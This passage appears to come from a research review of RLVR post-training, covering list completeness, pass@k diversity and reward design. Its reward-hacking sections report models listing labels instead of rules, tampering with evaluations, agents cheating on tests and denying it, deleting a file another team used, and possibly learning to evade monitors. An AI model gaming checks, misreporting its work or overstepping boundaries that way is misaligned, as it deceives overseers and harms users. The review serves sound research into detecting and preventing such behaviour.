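The base and tuned versions of each model got different prompts, though. The base models saw worked examples before each question, because without them they might not have understood what kind of answer was wanted. The tuned models got only written instructions. The examples probably helped the base models' F1, so tuning may improve F1 by more than the table shows. But every example also demonstrated a list of the right length, which may have kept the base models from stopping early, so tuning may have less effect on early stopping than the comparison suggests.

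The benchmark's way of sorting errors could also exaggerate the increase. It puts each response into only one category, and many base responses had other faults. The base version of Gemma, for instance, mixed two list formats in 15.6% of cases and wrote no list at all in 13.9%. Some of those responses may also have been short.

With reasoning switched on, the two tuned Qwen models almost never gave a list that was too short. They therefore still had the ability to give full lists but stopped early by default, as GPT-5.1 did on the word puzzles. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so training on other data, including good lists, could have hidden any harm from questions with one recorded answer.

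### Retrieving one item among several

To write a complete list from a document, a model has to find each item in it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests a basic part of that skill. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. The model is correct if it ranks that task above all the others. In the paper, "recall" means retrieving the one requested item, not the share of valid answers included in a list.

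OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 trials as a base model and 58 after SFT. The number of failures then barely changed, with 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. SFT on ordinary training data thus made the model much better at retrieving an item from its prompt, or at least at answering in the expected way.

Reinforcement learning on code had the opposite effect in a second test. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested copies of Olmo 3 7B saved during a training run that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. With ten pairs in the prompt, accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps.

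They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the correct task from the model's internal activations. On held-out prompts, the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend while the model's own accuracy fell. This hints that the information was still there and the model had become worse at using it. But a probe can pick up information that the model can't use, and the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that no information was lost.

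The drop in accuracy is also modest, only about twice its standard error with 300 trials per checkpoint, and it comes from a single training run. The training rewarded working programs, so the model may just have lost some skill at matching names to tasks, which has little to do with programming. The two results show that one stage can improve a skill that another weakens. Neither result measures whether a model retrieves all ten items when asked for all of them.

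### The dispute over many attempts

The best-known comparison of models before and after RLVR is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It tested several model families, sizes and training algorithms using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes models more reliable at reaching some of the base model's solutions, but causes them to lose the ability to reach others.

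One reply accepts the decline but explains it differently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute it to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k=256$, this rate is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1% and nearly zero when $p$ is 12.5%. RLVR usually samples eight answers per problem, so one correct answer suggests that $p$ is around 12.5%. Further training on that problem can then barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already favours. One success in eight can also be luck, but after allowing for uncertainty about $p$, the researchers still found that 97% of the potential gain lay with problems that had no correct answers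 among the eight.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the data, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so the total number solved fell. Some of this change must be chance, because a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Training only on problems with no correct answers so far was a more direct test, and it raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder test sets.

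Standard GRPO can't learn from problems where every sampled answer is wrong, because every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) centres its explanation on the point that the model has no successful attempts to reinforce on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning. Chen and colleagues addressed this by giving wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. Training then makes the wrong answers the model has tried less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers.

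Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), a training method based on this principle, skips problems the model already solves often enough. It was combined with a smaller reward for correct answers.

| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
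| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

GRPO reproduces the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported, scoring higher than the base model on a single attempt and lower at 256 attempts. BBG avoids that loss, but its single-attempt accuracy is slightly lower than GRPO's. The AIME differences look larger than they are because the competition has only 30 problems, and BBG and the base model are three problems apart at 256 attempts. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

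Part of the gain in single attempts may come from how the model presents its answers rather than from better reasoning. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box in a response, the base model's scores rose on every test set. Some of what RLVR usually teaches is therefore to put the answer where the verifier checks.

### Solutions that the base model practically never finds

With ordinary models, researchers cannot easily tell whether a solution is new or was just rare in the base model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. The language has rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". In pretraining,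 the model saw only single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a target letter, and it got a reward only for a well-formed answer that ended in that letter.

Solving the hard problems one step at a time took more tokens than the limit of 256 allowed. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these combinations on new problems. Combined steps were rare early in training and overtook single steps only after about 12,500 iterations, so a shorter run would have missed most of the effect.

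Models whose pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row went on to develop combined steps, while models pretrained on about as many reductions, but more scattered, did not do so reliably. Reinforcement learning built new procedures here from parts learned in pretraining.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it single steps with SFT. Within the token limit, the model then solved 39 of 40 easy circuits but rarely solved harder ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither the SFT examples nor the training problems had required.

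These results are strong evidence that RLVR can make available solutions that were previously out of practical reach. However, the harder problems follow the same rules as the easy ones and are hard because the ordinary solution is too long. With a higher token limit, the earlier model might have solved more of them step by step. Learning to compress a known procedure is a real gain, but it may be weak evidence about problems for which the model knows no procedure.

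### Theorem provers that run out of new proofs

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) studied models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved none of 244 test theorems, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model proved 38 with 16 attempts per theorem and 42 with either 32 or 64.

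The trained model rarely tried a new approach. For about half of the theorems, all 64 attempts opened with the same command, and the median theorem had only two different openings. When Burton varied the opening command or added a short hint, the model proved 55 theorems with 16 attempts at each and 60 with 64. Rewording the instruction without suggesting an approach left the total at 38, so the improvement came from changing the model's strategy.

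Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created the ability to prove theorems and also narrowed it. The first conclusion differs from the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results, because here the base model never catches up with the trained model. But the base model mostly failed to write a proof, and in 59% of its outputs it used Lean's placeholder for a missing one. DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning on this prover before reinforcement learning, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

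The narrowing may not be specific to reinforcement learning either. Goedel-Prover, which had only SFT, proved 90 theorems with 16 attempts and still 90 with 32. When the opening was varied, it proved ten fewer on average over three runs. Burton reads this as a sign that SFT and reinforcement learning narrow a model in different ways, but acknowledges that Goedel-Prover was the stronger model to begin with, so it may have had less to gain from help with its openings.

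### What remains in dispute

By July 2026, the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues found, and Chen and colleagues confirmed, that standard RLVR often lowers success over many attempts. The circuit experiment shows that RLVR is not always limited in this way, because the trained model solved problems that it almost never solved before training. It is still unclear how often ordinary training on mathematics and code makes such problems solvable, and whether the problems gained ever outnumber those lost without a change of method. The evidence comes mostly from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

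Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a base model would eventually produce any solution unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Failed attempts, however many, therefore can't prove that a solution was absent from the base model, and a claim that a model has gone "beyond the base model" is meaningful only if it specifies the number of attempts.

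Neither outcome would show whether tuned models leave out valid answers. A drop in pass@256 on mathematics means that the model no longer solves some problems in 256 attempts, and each of those problems has only one answer. Whether a model can solve them doesn't determine whether it writes complete lists or stops after the first item. The ListQA comparison tests this more directly. A cleaner version would give the base and tuned models the same worked examples and report recall separately from precision.

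## Evidence that rewards teach shortcuts

In 2026 several teams trained copies of a model that differed only in their rewards, to test whether a faulty verifier teaches a model to pass the check instead of doing the task. Most researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term when training produces an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The results differed widely, with a weak verifier greatly changing one model's behaviour and having almost no measurable effect on another's.

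### A rule for sorting trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains, at 20 levels of difficulty. Each puzzle describes the trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a minimal logical rule that explains the labels.

In the paper's simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A proper answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The shortcut is "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both answers, because both label each train correctly.

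To tell a rule from a list of labels, the researchers rename the trains and cars but keep the colours. A program then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. Suppose train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still makes t1 eastbound and t2 westbound, but the list fails because it has no label for either train. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models.

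Some shortcuts were easy to spot. GPT-5 mini answered one puzzle by listing ten trains as eastbound. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, but it identified each car by name.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Solved, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
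| GPT-5 mini, medium | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |
| GPT-5 chat version | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4 family (four models) | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |
| Ministral 3 (three models) | 0 | 0 | 2–7% |

According to the paper's text, GPT-5 mini produced 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and all the models together produced 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Three of these figures differ by one from the counts in the table. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, but the other models together also produced more in the harder levels (128) than in the easier ones (4).

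More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to solve more of the hardest puzzles and take more shortcuts. Helff and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on listing labels when they cannot find a rule.

The paper also concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that produced one had this training, although the paper only presumes so for OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not publish its methods. But RLVR did not always lead to shortcuts, as two of the three Olmo models produced none. The models with and without RLVR also differ in size, age and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of RLVR. The two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models are a fairer comparison, because version 3.1 had the same kind of training as version 3 but with a longer RLVR stage. Version 3.1 produced 13 shortcuts and version 3 produced none, which is consistent with longer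 training having a small effect.

### One model, two verifiers

Helff and colleagues then tested the cause by training two copies of the post-DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Think on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. The verifier that determined the reward checked only the labels for one copy and applied the answer to a renamed puzzle for the other.

The researchers scored both copies with both verifiers throughout, on a scale up to 10. In the first copy, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score for labels then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

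Only the verifier differed between the runs, so the experiment is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts. RLVR in general is unlikely to be the cause, because the released Olmo 3 7B was trained with RLVR on other tasks and produced no shortcuts on these puzzles. However, the experiment covers only one model, one kind of puzzle and one run with each verifier.

Renaming also catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list the features of every eastbound train, such as "has a red car and a short car, or has two blue cars, or ...". That answer would pass the renaming test even though it is still just a list. The second copy's small gap therefore shows that this copy stopped relying on names, but not that it found the intended rules.

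### Test suites with gaps

The loophole in the train puzzles works on every puzzle, but the gaps in ordinary verifiers tend to vary from task to task. For example, a few unit tests may miss a particular bug in one program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two programming benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution, and tests what happens when a model trains on such tasks.

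Zhang used 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection and a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, in one condition and from a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it publicly before seeing the data, and set 1.5 percentage points as the smallest loss that would matter.

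The main result was close to null. On exercises outside the training set, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the other group, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Both groups improved on the starting model.

The weak tests did reward wrong programs, though. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as time limits or errors in the stricter tests. The false passes were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the starting model to find exercises where the weak tests let errors through. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those exercises failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

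However, training did not make false passes more common. On 9 of the 11 exercises with the most persistent gaps, the starting model's accepted programs already produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as the trained model's did. Zhang concludes that the reward selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. GRPO partly explains this. When a correct and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so the update does not favour the wrong one. All the reinforcement goes to wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass, across three model families.

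Two other small models also showed no growth in runs of 800 steps, although the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

This result probably differs from the train experiment because the loopholes were of different kinds. Listing labels works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same habit, whereas a bug that goes undetected by three tests on one exercise seldom helps on the next. Neither study tested this explanation, and the models also differed in size.

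### Shortcuts learned from examples

A model can also pick up a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. Some models tamper with an evaluation so that it reports success when they haven't solved the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic puzzle in which a model can tamper with the evaluation, but researchers can always tell whether it really solved the puzzle.

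When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to tamper. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the reward had the same loophole. They then had another model, o4-mini, write solutions as training examples and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by tampering.

After supervised fine-tuning on the examples, the models still almost never tampered. Once reinforcement learning began, tampering increased quickly in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B ended up tampering in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

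When the tampered examples were removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever tampered after the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. For this model, the loophole in the reward led to habitual tampering when combined with a few bad examples, but not on its own.

The test gaming also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises, another language model judged whether programs that passed the visible tests had gamed them. The rate of gaming it found for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3% before the training to 38% after.

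Other researchers have found shortcuts harder to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit led to less cheating than the team expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer cheating from one problem to another, and found that gpt-oss models transfer it much more readily after supervised fine-tuning. A model's earlier training therefore seems to matter as much as the available exploits.

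Khalifa and colleagues' experiment suggests that models could learn to give incomplete answers in a similar way. If developers keep every example that passes a check, and the check accepts partial lists, the next model will learn from them. None of these studies tested this with lists.

### Cheating by deployed agents

Commercial models also cheat on tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, is now mostly of historical interest. It reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on a second set, perhaps because the model could see exactly how the second set was scored. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it said no every time. On one task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no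 difference.

In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Since then, a test by the security company Gray Swan has found large differences between developers in how often their models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

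Gray Swan's rates include both gaming a score and ignoring a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates cannot show which rewards caused the behaviour, because the developers' training is private. Some frontier agents cheat very little on these tests, so current training need not produce frequent cheating. METR warned, however, that punishing the cheating a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

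### When accepted errors grow

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse mathematically when a faulty verifier makes a model worse. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model answers correctly and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The expected reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is $q = p_H/p$.

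The reward depends only on $p$, so it can rise while the model gets worse. If $p$ goes from 50% to 60% and $q$ from 30% to 50%, the reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 30%.

To find out when $q$ grows, they follow the log-odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$ under exact gradient training:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

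Here $\dot z$ is the rate at which $z$ changes. The vectors $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers.

The first term in the brackets is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second is never negative and, for given gradients, grows with $q$, so it reinforces an error the model already makes often more than a rare one. But the first term can be negative and cancel the second, so a loophole doesn't always increase errors. The formula is consistent with both the widening gap in the train experiment and the flat error rate in Zhang's.

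Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so the record of prompts, answers and rewards is identical in both cases. The same argument applies to lists. A verifier that accepts partial lists gives the same rewards whether or not the user needed the full list, so the reward curve cannot show that answers are becoming less complete.

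Detecting the errors takes information from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which a reliable judge determines whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The training then adds a correction to each update,

$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A},$$

where $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the errors that the audits found and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Without $P_\perp$, the correction would simply make those errors less likely, and might lower the probability of correct answers too. The projection $P_\perp$ removes the part that would change how fast $p$ grows. Since $p_G = p - p_H$, whatever the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct answers. The guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the model makes, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward.

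One experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to rewrite a sequence of digits according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward.

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
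| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted answers audited | Not given | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | Not given | 95.2% |

The effect is so large partly because the researchers made the shortcut easy. Besides including the hint, they first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the check accepted. The experiment shows that a partial check can almost eliminate correct answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

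A developer can also look for a verifier's faults before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers and ran them through checkers with planted bugs. The faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers, while a stricter version accepted none. The study's "partial answer" category covers answers in the wrong format, not incomplete lists.

### From partial checks to partial answers

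The train shortcut is evidence that a model can learn to tailor its answers to a check, but not that it learns to omit things, since the models listed every case when they should have written a rule. The digit experiment is closer to evidence of omission because the model got only the checked part right, but it still filled the unchecked part with wrong digits instead of leaving it out.

Still, a verifier that accepts any list with at least one valid item gives a model no reason to add more items. If the verifier also rejects any list with a wrong item, longer lists are more likely to fail. For example, if each item independently has a 95% chance of being valid, a list of one passes 95% of the time and a list of four passes $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time, so training would favour stopping after the first item. Like the loophole in the train puzzles, this one works on every question, so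 Zhang's near-null result may not apply to it.

Verifiers sometimes reward partial lists. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. A language model, the verifier, set the reward by checking each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. A panel of three frontier models checked the same responses. When GPT-4o mini, the weaker verifier, set the rewards, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

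Across all the runs, the verifiers wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36% of these cases, the criterion required several things and the response contained only some of them, usually missing one. Only about 3% of the cases were what the paper calls incomplete enumeration, in which a response lists fewer items than the criterion requires. This category's share hardly changed during training, and the paper does not measure whether the model's lists became shorter.

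The same study also found an effect in the opposite direction. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model even when the verifier was strong, but judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. If most criteria reward mentioning something, a model can gain by saying more, much as some search agents list too many answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how rubrics that add up points also let a response miss a critical criterion and regain the reward by meeting easier ones.

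None of these experiments trained a model with a verifier that accepts partial lists and then measured its recall when a user asked for every answer. The claim that such a reward causes omissions therefore rests on inference. Results from search agents also show that reinforcement learning need not make lists worse. *KARL* (2026) trained search agents from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Training on questions with short factual answers cut the average search from 51.1 to 36.3 steps on questions the model already answered reliably, which could be a problem for lists that need longer searches. But a version trained on both these questions and open-ended biomedical ones scored higher than the starting model on QAMPARI, a benchmark of questions with many answers. Training on the biomedical questions alone raised the QAMPARI score from 45.9 to 50.8.

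## How a reward can score a whole set of answers

Developers can compute the reward from the whole list instead of accepting any list with one valid item. The formula they choose affects whether training favours short, padded or complete lists.

### Five rewards for the same lists

Suppose again that the valid answers are a, b, c and d, and that x is wrong.

| List | Any valid answer | Exact match | Correct items | Recall | F1 |
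|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| a, b, x | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a, b, c, d and six wrong items | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The any-valid-answer reward gives all these lists the same score. Exact match rewards only a perfect list, which a model may almost never write. If the model includes each of the four answers 60% of the time, independently, and never adds a wrong one, 13% of its lists are perfect. A third of groups of eight lists then contain no perfect list. With twelve valid answers, 98% of groups contain none. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, even if one list has eleven of the answers and another has two.

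A developer can also fix the number of slots and count the correct items, as Puri and colleagues do, with a separate reward for distinct items. The model then cannot stop early. It fills each slot with its best remaining candidate, and a wrong item lowers the score only if it displaces a correct one. With ten slots, the last list in the table earns full marks, though the user still has to find the four valid answers. Three slots would be too few to hold all four. This reward suits a request for the five most likely diagnoses better than a request for every allergen in a recipe.

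A reward based on recall doesn't fix the number of answers, but it also doesn't penalise wrong ones, so the safest policy is to list everything. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had to choose the right software tools for chemistry problems. When the reward was recall alone, it learned to call everything and reached an F1 of only 32.8%. Adding a precision term raised F1 to 95.4%, and the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the correct number on average.

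F1 penalises both omissions and wrong items, but a developer can unintentionally weaken the penalty. *A²Search* (2025), which trains search models on questions with several possible answers, mixes F1 with a constant, giving a reward of $(1-\alpha)+\alpha F_1$. For example, a question might have one valid answer, which is the model's best guess 60% of the time and always among its top ten candidates. If a list without the valid answer scores zero, a single guess averages 0.60 whatever the value of $\alpha$. Listing all ten candidates scores 0.84 with $\alpha=0.2$ but only 0.35 with $\alpha=0.8$. In *A²Search*'s training, the model learned to list many answers when $\alpha$ was small and few when it was large, and 0.4 gave a reasonable balance.

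### When another item raises F1

A list of $n$ items, $h$ of them correct, has an F1 of $2h/(n+m)$ if there are $m$ valid answers. Suppose that the model considers adding an item that is correct with probability $q$. The expected F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(h+q)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2h}{n+m}.$$

Multiplying out gives $(h+q)(n+m) > h(n+m+1)$, which simplifies to

$$q > \frac{h}{n+m} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

An item is therefore worth adding if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved more generally that the best cut-off for a system with accurate probabilities is half the highest F1 it can achieve. The cut-off never exceeds 50%, so an item more likely right than wrong always belongs on the list.

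Suppose there are four valid answers and the model has eight candidates, whose chances of being correct are 95%, 90%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The model adds them to its list in that order, and $h$ is now the expected number of correct items on the list so far.

| Item added | Chance of being correct | Chance needed | Expected F1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95% | 0% | 0.380 |
| 2nd | 90% | 19% | 0.617 |
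| 3rd | 80% | 31% | 0.757 |
| 4th | 50% | 38% | 0.788 |
| 5th | 40% | 39% | 0.789 |
| 6th | 20% | 39% | 0.750 |

The best list has five items, although only four answers are valid and the fifth item is probably wrong. F1 thus allows some over-listing, and more for a weak model, because an item's required chance of being valid falls with the F1. In the extreme case, a model can't tell which of its candidates are more likely to be valid. If four of ten candidates are valid, listing all ten gives an F1 of 0.57, while picking four at random gives 0.40 on average. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a system always does best by listing everything, which they consider undesirable when valid items are rare.

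The rule also depends on $m$, the number of valid answers, which the model has to estimate. Suppose the model has listed two certain answers and its next candidate has a 30% chance of being valid. It should stop if it estimates that $m$ is four, which puts the threshold at 33%, but add the candidate if it estimates five, which lowers the threshold to 29%. A model that underestimates $m$ will stop too early even if it estimates each candidate's probability accurately.

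A developer who cares more about omissions than wrong answers can replace F1 with $F_\beta$, which weights recall more heavily when $\beta$ is above 1. The same derivation gives $q > h/(n+\beta^2 m)$ as the condition for adding another answer. If two certain answers are already listed and four valid ones exist, the next answer's chance of being valid must exceed 33% under F1, 11% with $\beta=2$ and 67% with $\beta=0.5$. The 11% threshold would suit a list of possible diagnoses, and the 67% threshold would suit a list of faults in a program.

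Even a good formula gives the model only one number for the whole list. If a list has a below-average F1, GRPO makes all of it less likely, including its correct items. *PinGround* (2026), which trains a model to mark objects in images, scores each answer separately. It bases the credit on how much one false mark or one missed object would lower a perfect F1. With four objects, one false mark lowers F1 from 1 to 8/9 and one missed object lowers it to 6/7, so a miss carries a slightly larger penalty.

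### Matching answers in different words

To count correct items, a program has to recognise "NE Patriots" as the New England Patriots without giving a model credit twice for writing both names. One-to-one matching prevents double credit by pairing each listed item with at most one item in the answer key, and each item in the key with at most one on the list. If the model writes both names, one stays unpaired and counts as wrong. In the running example, a list with a, a second name for a, and b has two correct items out of three, so its F1 is 0.57.

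On ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran measure the word overlap between every listed item and every item in the key, then choose the set of pairs with the highest total overlap. A language model judges only those pairs, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the length of the list, not its square. They found that the simpler method of showing a judge both complete lists at once produced scores that agreed poorly with human grading. Matching by word overlap may pair paracetamol and acetaminophen with other items, because the two names share no words even though they refer to the same drug.

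Training requires many more scores than a benchmark, so speed matters. *SCRIBES* (2025), which trains models to extract facts from web pages, compares items by text similarity without a language model and pairs the most similar items first. This can miss the pairing with the highest total. Suppose the first listed item has a similarity of 0.9 to one item in the key and 0.8 to another, while the second listed item scores 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 pair first leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing totals 1.6.

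Matching that is too strict adds noise to the reward. In the chemistry experiment, one version of the reward also required the model to report each tool's numerical result exactly. Only 57% of the reported numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. This version was the least stable in training. *WebLeaper* (2025), which trains web-search agents to collect many items, therefore gives credit for any item that means the same as one in the key. It also allows for a key that has a few items too many or too few.

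### Answer keys with gaps

A set-level reward can favor leaving out valid answers when the key is incomplete. Suppose the key contains a, b and c but lacks a fourth valid answer, d. A model that lists all four gets an F1 of 0.86, while one that leaves out d gets 1. Both lists have the same recall, so the lower score comes from the precision term, which discourages padding but also penalizes valid answers missing from the key.

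Developers increasingly have language models write the answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues tested whether other models could find the mistakes in them. For each of 240 keys for the synonym task, they added two wrong words, removed two valid ones, or left the key unchanged.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words found | Removed valid words restored | Words added per unchanged key |
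|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller reviewers caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The largest restored more words, mainly by adding many words to every key. Some of those additions may be real synonyms that the dictionary lacks. GPT-5.1 similarly restored missing words 57% of the time but added words to 84% of the unchanged keys. A review that mostly deletes mistakes will therefore make keys more precise but not more complete.

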